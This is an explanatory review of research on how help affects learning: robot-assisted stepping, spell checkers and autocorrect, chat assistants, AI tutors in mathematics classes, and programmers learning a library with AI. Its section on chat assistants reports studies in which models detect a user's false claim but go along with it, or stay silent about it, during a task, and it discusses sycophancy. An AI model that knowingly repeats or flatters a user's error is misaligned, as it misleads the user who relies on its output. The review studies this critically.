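The learner and the robot respond to the same error, so the one whose force fades more slowly ends up supplying more of the correction. With each step, the 90% robot loses a tenth of its force and the learner loses about a quarter of hers, and the robot's force settles at 2.4 times hers. While the robot is helping, her steps look better than those of a learner with the 40% robot. If the help stops but the push continues, her next step is 3.1 cm too high, compared with 2.3 cm after the 40% robot and 1.9 cm for a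 learner who never had help.

Emken and colleagues derived the faster fading by minimising a weighted sum of the squared error and the robot's squared force. The robot's forgetting factor is then the learner's divided by 1 + *λK*², where *K* is the stiffness of the leg (3 newtons per centimetre) and *λ* is the weight on the robot's force. If *λ* is above zero, the divisor is greater than one and the robot fades faster than the learner does. With their *λ* of 0.1, the robot's factor is 0.76 ÷ 1.9 = 0.40.

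The researchers then tested the prediction by giving four people a robot with a forgetting factor of 0.90. After the four had adapted, the robot was cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. To find out what people had learned, the researchers removed the push and the help without warning, which makes someone who has learned to press down step too low. These four people showed less of this error than people who had practised against the full push.

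The faster-fading robot helped less over time but never stopped helping, because it kept reacting to the small variations in everyone's steps. Emken and colleagues then made it largely stop responding to errors within each person's normal range. Its help then faded to zero for all ten people, apart from brief returns after an unusually bad step, and they learned about as much as they had without help.

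The well-tuned robot therefore taught people no more than unassisted practice did, but they made smaller errors while learning, which matters if an error could cause a fall. Emken and colleagues accept that learning may be slower as a result. They also stress that healthy people adapting to a push within minutes are a poor model for patients who take months to recover. Learners' forgetting factors also varied widely, with an average of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.21. A robot with a factor of 0.6 would reduce its help faster than the average learner reduces her effort, but a learner with a factor of 0.55 would ease off faster than the robot, which could then end up doing the work for her. The arithmetic isn't specific to leg movements, but this experiment gives no reason to think that writers or programmers adjust their effort by the same rule.

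### Making errors larger

If people learn from errors, a robot might teach them more by enlarging errors than by removing them. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* reports that people learned to trace a curve better after practising with forces that increased their errors. The paper also notes an old opposing argument that people may remember the errors they make in practice and repeat them.

Whether guidance or error amplification works better may depend on the learner's skill. *Learning a locomotor task* (Marchal–Crespo, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2010 experiment with a pinball-like game, in which less skilled players learned more from guidance and more skilled players learned more from amplified errors. A 2008 study of stroke patients practising reaching movements found the same pattern, with guidance helping the more impaired patients and amplification the less impaired. This fits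 the "challenge point" theory that people learn most when a task's difficulty suits their skill. Beginners already make plenty of errors, but skilled players may need theirs amplified to have anything to correct.

Marchal-Crespo and colleagues got a different result with a simpler task. A robot moved one leg of each of 22 healthy people in a steady stepping motion, and they had to move the other leg in alternation. They practised with full guidance, with no guidance, with a force that pushed them further off course in proportion to their error, and with random shoves. After each kind of practice, they stepped for 100 seconds without help. Over the whole group, only practice with random shoves led to significantly smaller errors than practice with full guidance. The less skilled half improved after practising with the force that increased their errors and after practising with no guidance,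 while the more skilled half did not improve significantly after any of the four kinds of practice.

The researchers suggest that amplification made errors easier for less skilled people to notice, and that the shoves kept everyone alert. The study's design makes this hard to confirm. Everyone practised with guidance first, and the test that followed served as the baseline, so later improvements may simply reflect more practice. The researchers also used that baseline to sort people by skill, but some of those who did badly on it were probably having a bad run and would have done better next time whatever the robot did. The gains of the less skilled half also did not differ significantly between the kinds of practice.

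Amplifying errors can also discourage people. In *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification*, people learning a new way of walking felt less competent while a screen exaggerated their errors. The feeling passed once the exaggeration stopped, but a patient facing months of therapy might give up before then.

A human partner may be able to help a weaker learner without taking over. *Haptic Connection to a Partner Enhances Motor Learning Retention in Older Adults* (2026) used robots to link pairs of older adults so that each could feel the other's movements while both followed a moving target. The less skilled partners made smaller errors while connected, and an analysis of their learning curves showed that they retained more after a week than people who had practised alone. But a direct comparison of errors showed no difference between the paired and solo groups at any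 point.

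## Autocorrect, grammar checkers and chat assistants that repair what people write

Microsoft Word silently replaces some misspellings as soon as a writer finishes typing them. It underlines others in red and offers alternatives when she right-clicks. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can usually answer a question full of typos without correcting any of them, because it works out what the person probably meant. It can do the same with a broken formula or a question based on a false belief, and the person may get a sensible answer with no other sign that anything was repaired.

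For fluent writers, autocorrect mostly fixes typing mistakes. Language learners are more likely to misspell a word because they don't know how to spell it. In 2005, Rimrott and Heift judged that lack of knowledge caused 80% of the spelling errors in a set of texts by learners of German. Much of the research on whether correction affects learning has therefore involved people writing in a second language.

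### What people learn from spell checkers and autocorrect

*Can a ‘pedagogical’ spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?* (Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, 2021) comes closest to a direct test of silent against flagged correction. In the study, 107 students on summer courses in Spain listened to Spanish sentences and typed them out once a day for five days. One group used Word. Another used a "pedagogic" spell checker that marked each error, gave the right spelling and explained the rule. If someone typed *differente*, it displayed *diferente*, with some examples and a note that no Spanish word contains a double f. A third group used Notepad, which has no spell checker.

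Everyone took a test in Notepad before the practice and another three days after it. Each test included 26 words that learners often misspell. The researchers chose the words so that Word would silently correct errors in half of them and underline errors in the other half. Learners who had practised with Word improved significantly on the words it underlined (p = 0.001) but not on the words it corrected silently (p = 0.10). Blázquez-Carretero and Woore suggest that autocorrect stops learners from noticing their errors, and advise them to switch it off.

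The average numbers of errors, out of 13 for each kind of word, make the contrast look weaker:

| Practised with | Silently corrected words, before | After | Underlined words, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic checker | 6.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Word | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| No checker | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

(The column headings describe what Word does with each kind of word. The published averages for underlined words after practice appear to be swapped between the first two groups, since they match the reported totals only when exchanged, as they are here.)

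Learners without a checker also improved a little, perhaps because they were having four hours of Spanish lessons a day. The Word group's errors fell by 0.5 more than theirs on silently corrected words and by 0.8 more on underlined words. The gap between those figures is about a third of a word, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. The pedagogic checker had a much clearer advantage. After about the same amount of practice time, its users made 4.7 errors in total on the final test, compared with 8.4 for the Word group and 8.8 for the group without a checker.

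Fleming (2019), in *Tools That Teach Too*, found little sign that flagged corrections teach more than silent ones. In five experiments, people corrected short English passages full of misspellings, first without help, then with a tool, and then without help again. In the first experiment, 18 people used Word. Those with its spell checker later made 37% fewer errors than those with its autocorrect, but autocorrect had missed more errors during practice, so its users had seen fewer correct spellings. In three further experiments, Fleming used tools that fixed nearly every error, and the difference was no longer significant, though the samples were small enough to hide a moderate one. In one of these experiments, which used difficult words from a spelling contest, both groups later spelled far more words correctly than people who had practised without help.

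The last experiment compared seven kinds of practice in 126 participants. The table shows how many words people later spelled correctly without help, relative to people who had practised without help and adjusted for first-test scores.

| Kind of practice | Later unaided score |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.0 |
| Copying a passage with no misspellings | 2.3 |
| Spell checker, choosing the right word from a menu | 2.8 |
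| Silent autocorrect | 2.9 |
| Autocorrect that highlights each repair | 2.8 |
| Spell checker that deletes the misspelling, so the user types the whole word | 3.4 |
| Spell checker that shows the right word, so the user edits the misspelling | 3.8 |

Highlighting the repairs made almost no difference. But silent corrections were easier to notice here than in ordinary typing. Fleming had told people that the passages contained misspellings, and they had already tried to correct the same passages on their own. While typing, they could also compare the misspelling in the passage they were copying with the right spelling in their own text. Someone writing an email has no such comparison and isn't looking for one. These experiments suggest that people can learn from a silent correction if they notice it, while the Spanish experiment hints that they often don't.

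Only the people who edited the misspellings themselves did significantly better than those who copied a correct passage. The people who edited saw the wrong and right spellings side by side and had to find the difference. Liu, Fan and Paas (2014), in *Effects of digital dictionary format on incidental acquisition*, also found a benefit from extra effort. Among 45 Taiwanese students of English, those who typed words into a digital dictionary did better on a surprise spelling test than those who clicked on the words to look them up.

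An underline alone may be enough to get people to correct misspellings themselves. In *Correcting spellings in second language learners' computer-assisted collaborative writing* (2016), pupils typically deleted back to the faulty letters and retyped the word without opening the menu of suggestions.

### Marking an error or supplying the right form

An underline shows a writer where an error is but not how to correct it. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore describe a 2017 experiment by Lin, Liu and Paas in which 88 Taiwanese students proofread an English text with 23 misspellings. One group saw the errors underlined, two others also had either a menu of suggestions or a dictionary, and a fourth had no help. On a test without help straight afterwards, all three groups that had seen underlines were better at finding and correcting errors than the fourth. A day later, all three still found more errors,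 but only the groups that had used the menu or the dictionary corrected more. Underlining alone may therefore teach people to recognise a misspelled word but not to spell it correctly, which fits Ohlsson's theory.

Language teachers have long argued about whether correction helps. In 1996, John Truscott argued that correcting grammar in second-language writing is ineffective and even harmful, and that teachers should stop doing it. Dana Ferris replied in 1999 that the evidence was too limited to justify giving it up, and that selective, clear correction could help. Much of the dispute is about whether students who write better with corrections also write better without them. In a 2008 experiment, Truscott and Angela Yi-ping Hsu found that students whose errors were underlined revised their text more successfully than students whose errors were not. A week later, the two groups did about equally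 well on a new piece of writing.

Later evidence makes Truscott's position look too strong. In 2015, Kang and Han combined experiments on teachers' corrections and found a small to moderate improvement in grammatical accuracy on tests soon afterwards, with some evidence that it lasted. Accuracy improved by 0.60 standard deviations when teachers supplied the right form and by 0.36 when they only marked the error, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teachers pointed out the error in both cases, so this research can't show what happens when nobody does.

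Spell checkers can also change how carefully people read. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported an experiment by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, in which 33 undergraduates proofread a business letter in Word. The letter contained errors that Word did not mark and correct phrases that it marked as wrong. Without the spelling and grammar checker, students with higher verbal test scores left an average of 5 errors and students with lower scores left 12.3. With the checker on, the averages were 16 and 17. The students often accepted the false alarms, and those with higher scores overlooked more of the unmarked errors when the checker was on.

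Working on a single letter can't have deskilled anyone. The stronger students seem to have assumed that unmarked text was correct, and so left much of their skill unused. Someone who supervises an automated system could make the same mistake even if they were able to do the job themselves.

### How chat assistants respond to a user's mistake

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a caption about the Eiffel Tower, "built for the 1900 World's Fair", and adds that she wants only the caption. The tower was built for the 1889 fair. The assistant could write the caption and mention the error, use the right date without comment, or repeat the wrong one. If it corrects the date without comment, the caption is accurate but she may not notice the change. If it repeats her date, the caption is wrong and she has some reason to think she was right.

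Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, measured how often assistants correct false claims. They wrote 300 false claims on many subjects and gave eight models each claim both by itself and as part of a routine writing task. The task prompts included an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. Another language model classified each reply as correcting the claim or going along with it.

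| Model | Corrected the claim on its own | Corrected it within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 17% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% |

Most of these models could recognise nearly all the claims as false, but whether they corrected them depended heavily on the request. The figures probably exaggerate how often models leave false claims uncorrected in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten task prompts for each claim and reported how many it took before a model complied, which suggests that they counted a claim as uncorrected if any prompt produced compliance. Some of the missing corrections may also be due to the instruction against comments, although a user who asks for "only the caption" would presumably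 still want to know that her date is wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released new models, which may behave differently.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Qwen3.5-9B. They found that the false words were about as unexpected to the model within a task as on their own, and concluded that it still detected the error but complied with the request. This is not conclusive, since words can be unexpected for reasons other than being false. A further experiment gives better support. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when it corrected a claim and when it complied, then added that difference to its activity while it wrote new replies. Its correction rate rose from zero to 58% without it being given any new facts.

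*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports something similar in a small model, Minerva-7B. The model gave a false answer to 29 of 125 prompts containing a falsehood, but in 25 of those cases the researchers could still find the true answer in its internal activity. With the same 25 facts, the model made 18 errors when the prompt's wording presupposed the falsehood, but only 3 when it stated the falsehood as a premise.

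*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, about a quarter of which rested on a mistaken assumption. Five small open models answered these questions as fluently as the sound ones, and their confidence in an answer was little or no better than chance as a guide to which questions were flawed. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on people's own devices invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

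These studies measure whether a model accepts a falsehood, but none reports how often it corrects one silently. Chen and colleagues used only two categories, correction and compliance, so a caption that gave the right date without comment had to be counted as one or the other. Researchers have hardly measured silent correction by chat assistants, even though it is the behaviour most likely to improve people's work without correcting their mistaken beliefs.

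Sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, has received more attention. A sycophantic assistant fails to point out an error and often expresses approval instead. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from what they found, because their models were responding to the demands of a task and not to a user who wanted agreement. But a model can also resist a mistaken user without correcting her. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a user insists on a wrong answer. A model passes if it gives the right answer, or if it asks where the user heard the claim and doesn't endorse it. That question might make her doubt herself, but the model still hasn't told her that she is wrong.

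### When an assistant should stay silent

Someone who types "wether forecast Leeds" wants to know if it will rain. She probably knows how to spell "weather", and if she doesn't, she may not want to learn it now. An assistant that pointed out every typo would waste people's time and lead them to skip its comments, including the important ones.

False alarms are another reason for restraint. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that when a model is poor at checking the assumptions behind questions, such checking makes its answers worse in general. Caution can also make an assistant much less useful. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested a filter meant to keep models from answering more than 15% of questions with false assumptions. The filter met that target for four of the five models, but those four then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

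The companies' own rules favour telling users about errors that matter to them. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks for help with one bug. Claude should point out other bugs it notices, because the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to be sycophantic and to leave alone the parts of a text or program that the user did not ask them to change, though they may point out errors there.

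The constitution also allows for people relying on Claude for work they can't do themselves, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may want to learn to program or may only want the code. The standard is reasonable, but an assistant often can't tell which kind of person it is helping. A student and an accountant might paste in the same broken formula and ask for one that works. A one-line explanation of the error would take the accountant a few seconds to read, and it might be the only feedback the student gets.

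## Practice problems with a chatbot: school mathematics, fractions and logic puzzles

A student who pastes a practice problem into a chatbot usually gets a complete solution, whether or not she has tried the problem. If she hasn't, this is answer-giving. Several studies have compared people who practised with this help to people who practised alone, then tested everyone without it. In most of them, people with the help solved more problems during practice but fewer on the test. It is harder to tell why, because a ready-made answer removes both the work of solving the problem and the chance of getting it wrong.

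### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

In the autumn term of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They first reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

About fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions each. A teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards the students' grades. The researchers randomly chose how each class would practise:

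- Control classes had their textbook and notes.
- Plain-chatbot classes could also use GPT-4 through a chat window. A hidden prompt gave GPT-4 the problem and asked it to help the student solve it.
- Tutor classes used the same chat window with a much longer prompt.

The longer prompt was one attempt to settle the assistance dilemma. It included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. Its instructions to GPT-4 were to never give away the full solution, to ask for the student's own work before helping, and to start with the smallest useful hint. GPT-4 was also supposed to point out and explain any mistake the student had made, and to tell her whether any answer she proposed was right.

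One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Suppose a student thinks the slope is 2, because that is the number in front of x. If she asks the plain chatbot for the answer, she will probably get an equation to copy, and her mistaken idea about slopes will never come up. The tutor asks what she has done so far and warns her to rearrange the equation before reading off the slope. She finds that the slope is 2/3 and the line is y = (2/3)x + 13/3.

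The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Practice scores were 48% higher in the plain-chatbot classes than in the control classes, and 127% higher in the tutor classes. On the exam, the plain-chatbot classes scored 17% lower than the control classes, while the tutor classes scored about the same as the control classes. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, the plain-chatbot classes were 3.5 points behind instead of 5.4 (p = 0.003).

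The students didn't notice any of this. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control classes, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

### Copying from a chatbot that was often wrong

The researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Students might therefore have done badly on the exam because they learned wrong methods from it.

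Bastani and colleagues tested this by looking at exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong. The chatbot's wrong methods had no significant effect on scores for those exam problems, though there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did (p < 0.10). Both kinds of error clearly lowered practice scores by similar amounts. The students knew arithmetic fairly well, so if they had read the solutions, they should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The researchers concluded that many students were copying.

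The chat records support this. In the first session, 67% of the plain-chatbot students' opening messages about a problem repeated the question or asked for the answer, and in the fourth session 62% did. Among students using the tutor, the most common opening message by the fourth session was an attempted answer.

This is a bad sign for human oversight. The students were studying the subject and being graded on the work, but they left many of the errors uncorrected even though the system was wrong about half the time. The experiment can't show whether they were unable to find the errors or didn't look.

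It also leaves some doubt about whether an accurate chatbot would do the same harm. The researchers' statistical model can be used to estimate the effects on problems that the chatbot always got right. On those, the chatbot raised practice scores by 36 points, about as much as the tutor did (34 points). Much of the tutor's overall advantage in practice therefore probably came from having the correct solutions. The estimated loss on the matching exam problems was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

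The tutor differed from the plain chatbot in several ways at once. It had the right solutions, withheld them, asked for an attempt and pointed out mistakes. Fan notes that trials like this randomise which tool students get, not what they do with it, so they can't directly establish why one tool is better for learning than another.

A later trial suggests that a carefully designed AI tutor can help pupils learn as well as avoid harming them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils at British secondary schools used a mathematics platform that offered help by chat from either a human tutor or LearnLM, a language model adapted for teaching. A human tutor reviewed each message LearnLM drafted. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem correctly than those helped by human tutors alone. Human tutors are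 a more demanding comparison than a textbook and notes, but the trial doesn't show how much pupils would have learned alone.

### Fractions with an accurate assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. The researchers gave the assistant the solutions to avoid the problem of wrong answers. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems and then three more without help. During the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?". Anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, whichever group they were in. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

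The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows the results on the last three problems, which everyone did without help. I calculated the final column from the other two.

| Experiment | Practised with | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
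| 2: fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| 3: reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The first result is unreliable because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would fall below that limit when working alone, but could pass it by submitting GPT-5's answers. These exclusions, along with a few for failing an attention check, shrank the control group from 163 people to 120, but the AI group only from 191 to 185. In the extreme case where none of the excluded people could have solved any of the test problems, including them would bring the groups to 54% and 55%, and the difference would disappear.

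The second experiment gives a much better estimate of the effect on fractions than the first. Everyone took a three-problem pretest before the AI became available, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of it. This time they lost similar shares of the two groups, 12% with AI and 13% without. The control group also had a sidebar with worked solutions from the pretest during practice, so both groups lost some help when the test began. The gap between the groups on the test fell from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019). Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group solved 78% of the test and the control group 85%.

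In the third experiment, people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. They answered five questions with or without AI and then three without it. The gap between the two groups was 13 points, so the effect is not limited to arithmetic, although the final sample had only 168 people.

The groups also got different instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the AI. They also advised the control group in the reading experiment to take their time. These instructions may have led the control groups to work more carefully on the test as well as in practice.

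### Who learned that they were wrong

Both fraction experiments repeated one practice problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, on the test. Suppose someone adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. She gets 3/7 for the sum and 9/35 for the answer. In the control group, she submits 9/35 and immediately sees that the answer is 11/20. With the assistant, she can submit 11/20 without doing any of the work, and she gets no sign that her method is wrong. She may then use the same method on the test.

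Judging from the design, people who submitted the assistant's answers must rarely have triggered this feedback, because those answers were right. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the missing feedback caused the lower scores, and in the second experiment both groups had at least seen correct solutions to the pretest.

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%.

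People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Those who wanted to understand fractions may have asked for hints, and would perhaps have done better on the test anyway. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a crude measure of ability and an even cruder one of motivation.

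The people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, which also practised without AI. The two groups had similar pretest scores (about 78% against 76%). The assistant can't have caused the difference on the test if these people didn't use it. Differences between the kinds of people in each group could therefore be large enough to explain the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

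### Logic puzzles and the price of help

One way around this difficulty is to change how much help people use by changing its price. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this with 124 adults who solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues about the order of six objects. After a first attempt, people learned how many objects they had placed correctly and could try again before seeing the solution.

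Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then did a 20-minute session, then worked alone again. During the 20-minute session, one group had no help, while the others could click a button to reveal the position of one randomly chosen object. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. People earned bonuses for their points, which gave them a reason to do well both with and without help.

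| Help during the long session | Average requests | Gain in correct placements per minute | Seconds per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

People with cheap help asked for about twice as much of it and improved less, but the statistical evidence for both differences is weak. Wu and colleagues used one-sided tests and accepted results with p below 0.10. With the more usual two-sided tests, p would be about 0.14 for the difference in requests and about 0.20 for the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help. The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger. At the end, the group that had received cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without help (p = 0.01), with similar accuracy.

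The researchers also looked at how long people worked before asking for help. They called this the solo share. Someone who spends 90 seconds on a puzzle before her first request and 30 seconds afterwards has a solo share of 0.75, and someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. Their model of learning was roughly

change in skill = *a* + *b* × starting ability + *c* × solo share.

The estimate of *c* was 0.125 on a standardised scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.12. Solo share also predicted final performance slightly better than the number of requests did among people whose results the researchers had not used to fit the model.

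A plausible reason for this is that the count of requests is the same for someone who asks for help once immediately and someone who asks once after two minutes of thought. In the model, one extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute session was associated with an estimated 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions at the end.

The result is still fragile. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero, and it overlaps with the interval for the number of requests. People also chose how long to work before asking, and 33 of the 82 who could buy help never did. Those who kept trying may have been more interested in the puzzles, and so likely to improve more regardless of the help they had.

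### Ten years of mathematics exercises

All these experiments were short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial platform for learning mathematics. The records did not show who had used a chatbot, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

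The researchers used 3.2 million learning interactions to measure how the time students spent on word problems changed relative to graph problems. If students were using chatbots, their time should have fallen mainly for word problems, and only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If students had become faster in general, or the platform had changed, their time on both kinds should have changed. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. It fell by 9% among middle-school students and did not detectably change among fifth-graders, who are about ten years old.

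The researchers then analyzed 12.2 million response times from a placement test that some students take under supervision and others take at home. Relative time on word problems fell by about 12% in unsupervised tests and did not change in supervised ones. This makes it unlikely that students had simply become quicker at word problems.

The researchers measured learning with supervised test questions that the platform had assigned at random, because its usual algorithm chooses questions to suit each student. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. The 25% estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and its 95% interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

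Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use is likely to explain such opposite results. The results are strong evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that using AI while studying caused the decline on supervised ones. For example, if students had become worse at reading, they would have more trouble with word problems under supervision, while AI could hide the trouble at home. The study-time and test records also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who copied homework later failed test questions. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

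### Missing feedback, missing practice or less persistence

A lack of feedback on mistakes does not easily explain the Turkish result. The control classes had no software to tell them when they were wrong, and they earned only 28% of the marks in practice, yet they did better on the exam than the plain-chatbot classes. The tutor pointed out mistakes and told students whether their answers were right, but the tutor classes did no better on the exam than the control classes. The tutor's feedback may have helped students, but its hints may have cancelled out the benefit by doing some of the work for them.

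In the logic puzzles, everyone saw the solution to every puzzle, so a lack of right answers does not explain why people with cheap help improved less. The fraction experiments fit the feedback explanation better, since people who made errors saw the correct solution, while people who copied answers had no errors to learn from. But the people who made errors had also practised more.

A lack of practice could explain a wider range of results. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a Chinese county. Students began using AI at different times, so the researchers compared changes in their marks with changes among students who had not started. Six months after starting, students scored 18% higher on homework and spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams.

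About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users and got high scores on it, which suggests that they had handed the work to AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had exam scores similar to theirs. This is what one would expect if AI harms learning mainly by replacing practice. But the students who kept working may have been more conscientious, and students whose marks were about to fall for other reasons may have turned to AI.

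An experiment with undergraduates also suggests that a chatbot need not harm learning when people keep studying. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher on another test a week later. Both groups spent about the same time on the task. Most of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% had it do the work for them. Explanations may be more useful for learning about carbon capture than for learning to add fractions, which takes practice.

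Researchers could separate the effect of feedback from that of practice by having everyone attempt each problem before an assistant helps. They could then tell half the participants whether their attempt was right and give the other half a new problem without comment. None of these studies made that comparison.

Liu and colleagues emphasise a third explanation, that AI makes people less persistent. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary work takes too long, and if they never struggle through a problem, they may not find out that they can. People who had used AI skipped more of the later problems in the first and third experiments. In the second, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

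Skipping can explain only part of the lower scores, because the AI groups also did worse on the problems they attempted. Their success rates on those problems were 12, 4 and 7 percentage points lower in the three experiments. Some people may have attempted a problem without trying very hard, which would also count as low persistence, but low effort and lower skill would look the same in these numbers.

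Participants showed less sign of giving up in the studies where their results mattered to them. The Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades, and those in the plain chatbot group reported spending about as long on it as the control classes did. In the logic puzzles, where people earned bonuses for correct solutions, the group that previously had cheap help spent longer on each puzzle at the end. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how well they did, and tested them within minutes of taking the assistant away. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing it, and a test the next day would show whether the effect lasts.

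## Programmers learning a new library with an AI assistant

The trials with mathematics and fractions could not separate the effects of missing feedback from those of missing practice. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer by watching recordings of programmers at work and noting every error they encountered. Programmers who could use an AI assistant encountered fewer errors and scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Shen and Tamkin think they scored lower partly because they encountered fewer errors.

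### Two exercises and a quiz

Fifty-two programmers took part, most of them professionals or freelancers. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running operations concurrently. Trio lets a program do one job while another waits for something, such as a reply from a server. The first exercise was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The second was to retrieve a set of records and handle any that were missing.

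Everyone got instructions, starting code and a short explanation of the Trio concepts. They had 35 minutes for both exercises and could search the web. Half also had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could and paid them all the same amount.

Participants then immediately took a quiz without AI. In its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, they had to find faults in code, work out what code does, or explain a concept. The researchers left out code writing, partly because they thought it would matter less to people who supervise AI. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, says in its summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), that participants knew a quiz was coming.

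The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, or 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but the company's chart shows about 65% for the group without AI, which fits the 4.15-point difference better. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

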